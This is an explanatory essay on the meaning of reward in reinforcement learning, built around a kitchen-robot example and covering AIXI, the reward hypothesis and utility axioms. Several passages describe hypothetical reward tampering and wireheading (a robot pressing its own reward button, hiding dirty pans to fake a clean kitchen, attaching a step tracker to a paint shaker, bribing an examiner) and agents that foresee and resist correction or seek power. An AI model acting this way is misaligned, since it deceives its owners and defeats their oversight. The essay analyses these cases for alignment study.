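# Reward as a statement of preferences and reward as a signal from the world

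## Reward, utility and preference: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by acting and receiving a number, called the reward, in response. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and engineers teaching a robot to walk have rewarded it in proportion to its forward motion. The learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The same mathematics also describes the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals, as Haas recounts in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Researchers agree on most of that mathematics but much less on what the reward is. It could be a good that the agent receives, like wages, or it could be someone's attempt to say what they want to happen.

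Suppose a manufacturer builds a household robot to collect points. Every evening the robot's owner checks the kitchen and, if it is clean, presses a button that sends the robot one point. Is the robot's purpose to keep the kitchen clean or to collect points?

The robot might be working for points, for button presses, for a clean kitchen or for the owner's satisfaction. Usually the distinction makes no practical difference, because all four occur together. The robot scrubs the kitchen clean, the owner is pleased and presses the button, and the robot gets the point. But any of these steps can fail to lead to the next.

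| What happens | Kitchen clean? | Owner satisfied? | Button press? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot scrubs, the owner checks | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| The robot idles, the owner checks | no | no | no | 0 |
| The robot scrubs, the owner forgets the button | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| The robot hides the dirty pans in the oven | no | yes, until someone opens the oven | yes | 1 |
| The robot scrubs and bins an heirloom pan; the owner keeps to the deal | yes | no | yes | 1 |
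| The robot presses the button itself | no | no | yes | 1 |
| A mouse gnaws the wire and shorts it | no | no | no | 1 |

### The decision problem

The standard model of the robot's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps, here evenings. At each step the world is in some *state* $S_t$ and the agent picks an *action* $A_t$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that depends only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property: last week's cooking matters only through the grease it left behind. Finally, a reward function attaches a number to each state. (Some versions attach it to the action as well.)

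In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) identify three assumptions in the model: that the agent can freely choose its actions, that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, and that the designer can assign rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. They accept the first two as roughly true of agents and the universe, and question the third.

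The modeller decides how much to include in the state. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the positions of dirt and obstacles may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, while for an agent at work in the wider world the state might have to be the entire universe as physicists conceive of it. The kitchen robot falls somewhere between the two. If its state records only dirt, we cannot describe the evening with the mouse, because the model contains no wire.

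Everything the agent cannot change at will counts as *environment*. As Haas notes, this can include parts of the agent's own body. The robot's arm is therefore part of the environment, and so are the button and the wire, even if the manufacturer builds them all into the robot's casing. The robot cannot make a point arrive just by deciding to, but it may be able to reach the button.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with *discounting*, which means that each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

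$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Over two evenings with $\gamma = 0.9$, if the robot gets a point on both, the return is $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. If it gets a point only on the second, the return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

The *value* of a policy from a given state is its expected return, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Suppose the drain is half blocked. If the robot scrubs tonight, it earns a point tonight, but on each later evening the kitchen comes clean with a probability of only 0.2. If it clears the drain tonight, it earns nothing tonight and a sure point on every later evening. Over two evenings, scrubbing is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 1.18$ and clearing the drain is worth 0.9, so scrubbing is better. Over three evenings, scrubbing is worth about 1.34 and clearing the drain 1.71, so the better policy changes even though the reward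 function stays the same. Clearing the drain never earns a point in itself. Similarly, in Haas's example, grinding coffee beans has expected value because it leads to coffee, though only drinking the coffee is rewarding.

In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox matches terms across several fields. What utility theorists call utility corresponds to the return, the whole sum of rewards. The reward at a single step has no counterpart in utility theory.

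### Signal, function and intention

People use the bare word "reward" for at least three different things.

The *reward signal*, also called the observed reward, is the number that reaches the agent at a given step, such as the point that came down the wire on Tuesday. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each situation, whether or not anyone computes or receives that number. In the kitchen story, the manufacturer built in the rule "one point if somebody presses the button." "One point if the kitchen is clean" is also a reward function, although no machine in the house computes it. The *intended reward* is the number that would arrive if the signal matched what the owner wants. It is 1 on the evening when the owner forgets the button, and 0 on the evening of the hidden pans.

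Distinguishing the rule from the signal matters because either can go wrong. When the mouse shorts the wire, the signal departs from the rule, which hasn't changed. When the robot throws away the heirloom pan, the signal follows the rule exactly, but the rule leaves out something the owner cares about.

Even professionals often write bad reward functions. Knox and his co-workers checked published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. In Knox's toy version, the car gets one point for each stretch of progress and loses one for a crash, so the drive that crashes earns $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 3$ and staying parked earns 0. Of the nine published functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return. The fault lay in the formulas, not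 in a broken sensor or a car exploiting its reward function.

Writers on reinforcement learning do not all distinguish these terms in the same way. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that some treat the reward function and the reward signal as identical, while others treat the signal as only limited and perhaps distorted information about a "true reward function", which defines the real goals people have for the agent.

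### Whose wants, and in what form

The owner is the robot's *principal*, the person or group on whose behalf the agent is supposed to act. The simplest description of what a principal wants is a *preference ordering*, a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. A robot rarely controls outcomes completely, so the ranking also has to cover *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number such that the better of two lotteries always has the higher expected number. Not every ranking allows this, and the axioms of utility theory state which ones do.

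Choosing reward values is much harder when they must correctly rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, as well as the outcomes themselves. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, which puts the three outcomes in the right order. But a trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$, so it ranks above staying parked, even though the human in the example would rather stay parked. For staying parked to rank higher, the crash would have to return less than −90. Knox therefore counts a reward function as perfectly aligned only if it orders lotteries as the human stakeholder does.

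### Four readings of the number

On the *signal reading*, the agent's goal is to maximise the reward it receives. The robot's goal is therefore to get points, and points from the mouse count as much as any others. Some authors call this reading constitutive, because the signal makes up the goal rather than indicating some further goal. It is the usual textbook account and is often presented with the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of such signals.

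On the *encoding reading*, a reward function is a numerical representation of somebody's preference ordering. A kitchen robot's purpose is then to bring about whatever its owner ranks higher, presumably a clean kitchen with the heirloom pan still in it, and the reward points only record that ranking. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) adopts a version of this reading, in which the reward is a function of the agent's actions and observations that represents the agent's preferences. The environment need not supply a special reward signal, but if one appears among the observations, the function may simply copy it. The encoding reading leaves open whose preferences the function represents. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) separates the case where the agent holds the preferences from the case where a designer holds them and wants a separate agent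 to pursue them. The kitchen robot is an example of the second case.

On the *evidential reading*, a reward is an observation from which the true objective must be inferred. The robot's goal is whatever the owner intended, and each press is evidence of that intention. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extends this reading to a reward function that a designer has written out in full, treating it as "merely" an observation about what the designer wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly models reward as a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly, and recommends caution or human review when the uncertainty about it is large.

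On the *training reading*, reward is what changes the agent during learning and need not be anything the agent wants. To learn what the robot wants, you would have to find out how a year of button presses has changed it, because the points alone don't tell you. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a similar system, which a human trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Turner expects the presses to reinforce the computations that led to the trash getting put away, and sees no reason why the trained system should go on to seize the button. Byrnes, in *Reward button alignment*, makes nearly the opposite forecast. If an AI of a certain brain-like design gets a few presses and watches the button on video, it will generally come to want the button pressed. Turner is writing mainly about algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, whereas Byrnes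 is writing about systems that plan with a learned model of the world. So the robot could end up wanting button presses, but that is a prediction about a particular kind of training, not part of what the word "reward" means.

A person can hold more than one of these readings, because they concern different things. The encoding reading concerns what a reward function represents, the evidential reading what an incoming number indicates, and the training reading what that number does to the machine. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the true reward function as an expression of the designer's preferences over outcomes, which is the encoding reading. It then assumes that the agent does not know this function and optimises a stand-in, such as one that engineers infer from people's choices. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) traces the confusion to the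 standard model itself, in which the same number both updates the agent's estimates and is the target those estimates are about. On the evidential reading, the signal only updates the estimates.

For long periods, none of this affects what the robot does. If $r(s)$ is the number that arrives in state $s$ and $r^*(s)$ is the intended reward, then a policy that only leads to states where $r(s) = r^*(s)$ has the same return whichever of the two is summed. The two are equal, for example, on evenings when the owner checks a kitchen that the robot has actually scrubbed or left visibly dirty. As long as scrubbing is the only way to get a point, a robot that pursues points and a robot that pursues clean kitchens will both scrub, and a log of a thousand such evenings would look the same for both.

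The point holds on more than one reading of reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose designer tests it only on terrain without lava. The designer cannot tell from these tests whether the reward function penalises lava or ignores it, since the robot drives the same way in both cases. Turner, using the training reading, considers an agent that gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal. The goal happens to be the only red object around, so selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

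The two readings of reward diverge only when the signal no longer matches the state of the kitchen. This might happen when the robot discovers the oven, or when its arm first reaches the button. Reaching the button makes wireheading possible, which means raising the reward signal by taking over its measurement or delivery without doing what the signal was meant to reward.

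## Reward as a quantity received from the environment

### The textbook account

If reward is a signal from the world, a point counts the same whether the owner or a mouse sends it. Most students of reinforcement learning first meet this view in the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. In their account, the environment sends the agent a single number at each time step, and the agent's "sole objective" is to make the total as large as it can over the long run. The agent estimates how good a situation is only because the estimate helps it get more reward later.

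The idea that the environment sends the reward fits the kitchen robot, which receives its points over a wire, better than it fits animals. A gazelle calf that falls over while learning to run receives no signal from the savannah. Sutton and Barto accept that the body itself presumably computes the reward, in machines as well as in animals, but they still count the reward as external because the agent cannot change it at will. The boundary between agent and environment marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". An agent may know exactly what earns a reward and still have to earn it, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

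Another reason Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent's control is that how the reward is computed defines the task, so an agent that could set its reward as it liked would have no task left.

A few pages later they describe reward differently, as "your way of communicating to the robot what you want it to achieve". They advise rewarding a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In one exercise, a designer gives a robot one point for escaping from a maze and nothing at any other time, without discounting. The robot shows no improvement, and the student has to explain why. The robot collects one point whether it escapes in ten steps or a thousand. With the more usual reward of −1 for every step inside the maze, it would collect −10 in the first case and −1,000 in the second.

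If reward is a signal from the environment, the slow robot has done nothing wrong, because it has received all the reward available. It has failed only by the standard of what the designer wanted, which the signal does not include. In the same chapter, the authors use the signal reading to describe the agent's problem and the preference reading to advise the person who sets that problem.

### The reward hypothesis

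According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton put forward a more ambitious version of the view in 2004. He proposed that we can understand any goal or purpose as an attempt to make one quantity as large as possible. That quantity is the total an agent can expect to collect over time from "a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number.

There are two claims here. The first is that a running total of numbers can express any goal. The second, implied by the word "received", is that the numbers reach the agent from somewhere else. Bowling and colleagues gave a precise answer to the first by working out the five axioms that preferences must satisfy for such a total to represent them, but their answer leaves open where the numbers come from. Hadi, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, reports a seminar in March 2026 at which a participant asked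 Abel, one of Bowling's co-authors, how the two questions are related. Abel replied that researchers can address them independently, though each has some bearing on the other. Someone could therefore accept that a running total can express every goal and still think that the agent works out each number for itself from what it sees.

### AIXI

The mathematical definition of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, includes the agent receiving reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI more as a formal definition of ideal intelligence than as an algorithm, since no computer can do its calculations exactly.

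At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, an observation paired with a reward. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward is a separate number, so AIXI doesn't have to judge from the image how good things are.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains what the theory is for: except in special cases, we know neither the environment nor the utility function in advance. AIXI deals with both unknowns by the same means. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, where the program takes in actions and puts out percepts, rewards included. Before any experience, an environment $\nu$ has a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves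 the weight. As percepts arrive, weight shifts towards the environments that predicted them. With symbols from *Quantum AIXI* (2025), we can say that AIXI follows the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{m-t} r_m \right]$$

The bracket contains the discounted return from now until the agent's last step, $m$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ averages this return over what might happen if the agent followed $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, and the outer sum averages the result over environments, using their current weights $w_\nu$.

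*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as uncertain about the reward function as well as about how the world works. This is uncertainty about which rewards will arrive, not about what people want. Suppose the kitchen robot reasons like AIXI and knows that scrubbing earns one point an evening. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to polishing the silver earning three points an evening, and 0.8 to polishing earning nothing. It has time for only one job each evening. With one evening left, polishing has an expected value of 0.6 points, against 1 for scrubbing. With three evenings left and no discounting, the robot can polish tonight and then stick with whichever job earns more points, for an expected total of $0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.4$ points, against 3 for scrubbing every evening. It therefore polishes the silver tonight, without considering whether the owner likes polished silver.

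The same arithmetic determines how such an agent treats its own end. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. The risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With discount factors of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth ⅔. If 3 is subtracted from both rewards, the risky reward is still one point higher than the safe one, but playing safe is now worth −2 and taking the risk −⅓. This is because the agent receives 0 once the interaction ends, which is better than continued losses. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin and colleagues on the suicidal behaviour of agents whose rewards are all negative. The subtraction makes the agent prefer to risk its own end,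 though whoever sets the rewards might think of it as a mere change of scale.

The theory does not need a reward channel. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over the whole history of actions and percepts, so the percepts need not include a reward. They do this partly for safety. They think AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give it, and they want a class of agents whose goals a user can specify.

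### The line between agent and environment

AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment, with which it exchanges messages. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016), who programmed small working versions of such agents, calls the model implicitly dualistic, since a real agent is part of its environment. If the agent is part of the environment, the idea that reward comes from outside the agent needs some defense.

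One could object that the world only changes state, and the agent turns that change into a reward. When the robot scrubs the tiles, it removes grease, but something still has to convert that change into a number. In the kitchen, this conversion involves the owner's thumb, the button and a receiver in the robot's casing. Similarly, when Phil, a character in Sutton and Barto's book, has milk in his bowl at breakfast, the enjoyment occurs in him.

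Sutton and Barto can accept nearly all of this. They already suppose that the body computes the reward, and the agent in their sense is only the part that chooses. Taha reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas made much the same point about people. Someone who likes pizza cannot simply decide to dislike it, because people don't control such likings even though the likings are inside them. The objection does rule out the idea that rewards exist in the world ready for any agent to collect. Two agents in the same kitchen can get different rewards from the same clean floor, and whoever built their converters determined that difference.

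Another objection is to the distinction between the reward function and the environment. In a dialogue with Pope and Grietzer, Lang imagines an agent rewarded for winning a partly cooperative board game among people who cooperate only with a player who treats them well. Let $W$ be 1 if the agent wins and $N$ be 1 if it is nice, and let each be 0 otherwise. Nobody in this environment wins without being nice, so a reward of $W$ and a reward of $W \times N$ are equal in every game that can take place. Replacing one with the other changes what the reward is "about" without changing any signal. Pope concludes that we might as well count the other players' insistence on niceness as part of the reward function.

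I think the argument works only while the company stays the same.

If the agent is among people who give in to bullies, $W$ rewards winning by bullying, while $W \times N$ does not. Both functions fit the record of past games, but the designer's choice between them already settles what happens in the new game. Lang has a similar doubt about people, who are generally sociable but often lose much of their morality when they become powerful. Grietzer defends the distinction as software modularity, which is useful to researchers who try different combinations of environment and reward function. Pope agrees that the distinction is sometimes useful, but warns against treating a component's label as if it had effects of its own.

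The case for keeping reward outside the agent is mostly practical. A designer can decide what to reward and leave the learning algorithm to find out how to get it. Engineers can also compare two algorithms' scores on the same task, which would mean little if each algorithm assigned its own scores. But keeping reward outside the agent does not guarantee that the agent will leave it alone. The kitchen robot cannot create a point just by deciding to, but it may still reach the button. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, list among the standard criticisms of reinforcement learning the delusion box, a device with which an agent feeds itself whatever percepts it likes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the boundary between agent and environment among the field's open questions.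 They argue that the boundary is hard to locate because researchers have a standard model of an environment but not of an agent.

### Rewards grounded in consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that reward should come from the world in a stronger sense. They say that language models typically learn from human prejudgement, as when an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. The assistant then cannot discover a better plan that its raters fail to appreciate. A grounded reward measures what happened afterwards, such as the user's resting heart rate, a student's exam result or the tensile strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting that a cake was tasty after eating it, because they are measuring a consequence rather than predicting it from the recipe.

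Silver, Sutton and others had argued that almost any such signal might be enough to produce intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that knowledge, perception and other abilities could all arise in the service of maximising reward. But an agent that maximised one fixed measurement would be of little use to people with their own goals. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward function, perhaps a neural network, that selects and combines measurements to suit the user. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the function might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

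A reward computed from measurements of the world can also depend on somebody's preferences. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of activity and sleep, and a month of early-morning runs adds two units of activity and reduces sleep by one unit. If both weights are 1, the reward rises by 1. If the weight on sleep is 3 instead, the reward falls by 1. Data from a heart monitor or step counter can't determine which weights are right, because the weights express what somebody cares about.

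In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user's feedback adjusts the reward function over time. They describe two levels of optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals below it. A footnote adds that one could also treat the human feedback as the single overall reward. Either way, somebody has decided that the user's reported satisfaction is what counts. The contrast they draw with prejudgement still holds, because it concerns when people judge and what they know by then. For example, a user who feels exhausted after a month of early runs knows something that the expert who approved the plan did not.

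Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful agents will learn in this way but objects to the plan for choosing their rewards. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for results in a Spanish exam can bribe the examiner. Byrnes reads the two-level proposal as a small learner that sets the weights on perhaps 100 measurements in response to two buttons marked good and bad, but admits that this reading is a "big if". Byrnes argues that every setting of the weights would lead a capable enough agent into dangerous behaviour, and calls the range of settings a "100-dimensional snake pit". Byrnes can therefore accept that the weights state a preference while denying that any combination of these measurements states the user's preference.

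Silver and Sutton expect to correct such errors as they go. They say that signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward before a paperclip-making agent consumed all of the Earth's resources, but that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Byrnes thinks correction by trial and error works well today and will keep working for a while, but fails when an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and treats it as another obstacle. They therefore disagree less about grounded rewards than about whether people will still be able to change the rewards after they discover a problem.

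In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes traces the problem to rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Under such rewards, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes would rather study reward functions that also respond to what the agent is thinking, as human social instincts seem to. Sutton and Barto could still place such a reward outside the agent, provided the agent could not change it at will. This condition is harder to meet when the reward depends on thoughts. Byrnes gives the example of pride, where people can give themselves a little reward at any moment by imagining that a friend approves.

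## Reward as an encoding of a preference ordering

In the encoding view, a reward function is a numerical record of what somebody prefers, whether or not anyone ever sends the numbers to a machine. Only preferences that meet certain conditions can be recorded this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out these conditions for single choices in the 1940s, and reinforcement learning researchers have since extended them to long sequences of events.

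### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot ranks three possible evenings. In A, the best, the kitchen is clean and every pan is still there. In B, the second best, the kitchen stays dirty. In C, the worst, the kitchen is clean but the heirloom pan is in the bin. Reward values of 1, 0.2 and 0 fit this ranking, as do 1, 0.9 and 0. A robot that could predict the outcome of every action with certainty would behave the same with either set.

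Now suppose the robot's only way to clean the kitchen puts the pan in the bin half the time. Cleaning is then a coin flip between A and C, with an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. If A, B and C are worth 1, 0.2 and 0, the robot should take the gamble, because 0.5 is more than 0.2. If they are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, it should leave the kitchen dirty. Both sets of values rank the sure outcomes in the same order, so the ranking alone can't determine what the robot should do. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, such a ranking does not specify how much we value each outcome.

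We can measure how much the owner values B by asking about lotteries between A, the best outcome, and C, the worst. We set the value of A to 1 and of C to 0, then vary the probability of A until the owner finds the lottery exactly as good as B. If that probability is 0.9, B is worth 0.9. The same procedure works for any number of outcomes between the best and the worst.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply 1, 0.9 and 0 by 20 and add 10, we get 30, 28 and 10. The coin flip is now worth 20 and still loses to B. Multiplying the rewards by any positive number and adding any constant preserves the same preferences. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore argues that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. It compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. Two reward functions that order behaviour the same way mean the same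 thing, just as an active sentence and its passive version do.

### The four axioms

The procedure assumes that the owner has a break-even point and answers consistently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function of the required kind exists exactly when a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
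- *Transitivity*: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", whatever the odds of heads.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

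A group's majority preferences can easily violate transitivity, even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose three flatmates share the robot. One ranks scrubbing above polishing above laundry, another ranks polishing above laundry above scrubbing, and the third ranks laundry above scrubbing above polishing. By two votes to one, they prefer scrubbing to polishing, polishing to laundry, and laundry to scrubbing. For any reward $r$, the differences $r(\text{scrub}) - r(\text{polish})$, $r(\text{polish}) - r(\text{laundry})$ and $r(\text{laundry}) - r(\text{scrub})$ add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, as these preferences would require. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this identity to show that there may be no single reward that fits the pooled preferences of several people, even if the model distinguishes perfectly between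 the options.

Independence fails when a goal includes a limit on an average. Suppose the owner wants the cleanest possible kitchen, provided that the robot uses at most 10 litres of water an evening on average. A thorough wash takes 12 litres and a quick one takes 8, so the owner prefers the quick wash. Now suppose the robot washes only if a fair coin lands heads. The thorough wash then averages 6 litres and the quick one 4, so both are within the limit and the owner prefers the thorough wash. Bowling and colleagues use a case like this to argue that constrained goals don't refute the reward hypothesis. They point out that such goals also violate the principle that what is best after an event should not depend on what might have happened instead, which is harder to give up than independence. An owner who chose the thorough wash before the toss no longer wants it once the coin has landed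 heads, because it will then take 12 litres.

How widely to apply the independence axiom is a choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it to chance in the environment but not to randomness in the agent's own decisions. Under this restriction, the bonus for varied behaviour that some learning algorithms include follows from the axioms instead of violating them.

Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. If a clean kitchen is worth 1, a dirty one 0 and a house fire −1,000,000, the robot should clean whenever the risk of fire is below about one in a million. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but never to zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies an owner who would accept no such risk. Two numbers can represent this owner's preferences, one for safety and one for everything else, and the robot compares the second only when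 the first is tied. The paper builds on a theorem by Hausner, who showed that preferences meeting the three axioms other than continuity can always be represented by such an ordered list of numbers.

An owner with these preferences would get very little cleaning, because the robot would stand still whenever that was even slightly safer. Most people who say that safety comes first still accept small risks, such as boiling water in the kitchen, so a very large finite penalty may describe their preferences better than an infinite one.

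### From single outcomes to histories

The robot works every evening, so the owner's preferences concern whole histories. The four axioms still give each history a utility, but even if each evening can go only two ways, thirty evenings have over a billion possible histories. We could define tonight's reward as how much tonight changes the history's utility, but that change might depend on every earlier evening. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest event. Bowling and colleagues identified the one further condition that preferences must meet for a Markov reward to represent them.

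They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t$ be an event, such as one evening in the kitchen, and let $A$ and $B$ now stand for any two histories that could follow it. Write $t \cdot A$ for the history in which $t$ happens first and then $A$. The condition is that putting $t$ first multiplies the strength of the preference between $A$ and $B$ by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which may depend on $t$ but not on $A$ or $B$. In terms of lotteries, with $\sim$ for "exactly as good as" and $q$ short for $1/(1+\gamma(t))$:

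$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A$$

If $\gamma(t) = 1$, each side is a fair coin flip between the two histories, with $t$ placed before one of them. The person doesn't mind which history comes after $t$.

According to their theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function $r$ and a discount function $\gamma$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

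for every event $t$ and later history $h$, where $u$ ranks lotteries by their expected value. Getting from the axioms to the formula takes only a few lines. Give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of $t$ alone. Put $h$ for $A$ and the empty history for $B$ in the condition above. Taking utilities and multiplying by $1 + \gamma(t)$ gives the formula.

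With $r = 1$ for a clean evening and $\gamma = 0.9$, two clean evenings are worth 1.9, as in the standard model. Here the sum and the discount follow from the preferences, whereas the standard model assumes them. An event with $\gamma(t) = 0$ ends an episode, since nothing after it counts.

We can still multiply every reward by a positive constant without changing the preference ordering, but we can no longer add a constant to every reward. Without discounting, adding 1 to each reward adds 30 to the total for a history of thirty evenings and only 3 to the total for a history of three. This is why subtracting 3 from every reward changed what Wyeth and Hutter's agent preferred.

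People often fail to discount consistently. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. With a constant daily discount factor $\gamma$, waiting the extra day is better on both dates if $110\gamma > 100$, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.91, and on neither date if $\gamma$ is below that, so no constant discount fits both choices.

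Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a looser condition, *memorylessness*, under which past events don't change how a person ranks what could happen next. Each event then has a reward and a positive multiplier, which can exceed 1, on everything after it. Suppose the robot can book its owner a trip, worth 2, or cook a good supper, worth 1. The trip halves how much tomorrow's kitchen matters, because the owner will be away half the day. A spotless kitchen tomorrow is worth 4 and a passable one 3.5. The supper and the passable kitchen come to $1 + 3.5 = 4.5$, while the trip and the spotless kitchen come to only $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$, even though they have the higher reward on each day.

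Their stronger axiom, *additivity*, excludes this. It sets every multiplier to 1, so utility is the sum of the rewards and each part of a history can be improved separately. If only the first and final states matter, as in chess but not in figure skating, utility is the value of the final state minus the value of the first.

Promises are a problem for all of these formulas. If the robot promised on Monday to leave the silver alone, polishing it on Tuesday is worse than if it had made no promise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives promise-keeping as an example of what Markov rewards cannot easily express. The modeller can add the promise to the state, but must know in advance that promises matter.

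### Whose observations count

Bowling and colleagues distinguish two kinds of goal. A goal is *subjective* if the preferences concern the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent can compute the reward itself. A goal is *objective* if a designer holds the preferences and they concern what the designer observes. The theorem still holds with the designer's observations in place of the agent's, but the reward may now depend on things the agent never sees, so the designer has to supply it. In their version, the designer also applies the discount before sending the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the designer sends 0.81 points for a clean kitchen on the third evening, and the robot adds up the rewards without discounting them.

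An owner can therefore reward the robot for removing streaks that its camera can't detect. But "objective" does not mean that the reward follows the facts, because two histories that look identical to the owner must get the same number. If the robot hides the dirty pans in the oven, it earns its full point until someone opens the oven door. The hidden pans would lower the reward from the start only if the designer observed the complete state of the environment, a special case that Bowling and colleagues also discuss.

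### Tasks that no reward expresses

Before this theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had studied the problem from the designer's side in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function for Bob, a learning agent who will maximise it. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they found a task and an environment in which no Markov reward can express that task.

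Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and Bob must take a different action in each state. Suppose Bob is a robot that cleans the kitchen and the bathroom in turn and owns a red sponge and a blue one. Alice doesn't care which sponge he uses where, as long as he doesn't use the same one in both rooms. Let $k_{red}$ be the total discounted reward from using the red sponge in the kitchen, and define $k_{blue}$, $b_{red}$ and $b_{blue}$ the same way, with $b$ for the bathroom. The acceptable policies earn $k_{red} + b_{blue}$ and $k_{blue} + b_{red}$, and the unacceptable ones earn $k_{red} + b_{red}$ and $k_{blue} + b_{blue}$. The two acceptable policies therefore earn the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, $V$, that total is $2V$. Neither unacceptable policy can earn more than $V$, so each earns exactly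 $V$, and Bob has no reason to avoid them.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. Using the red sponge in the bathroom is good if Bob used the blue one in the kitchen and bad if he used the red one there, so a past event reverses a preference about what comes next. Including the last sponge used in the state fixes this, because Alice can then reward Bob for switching.

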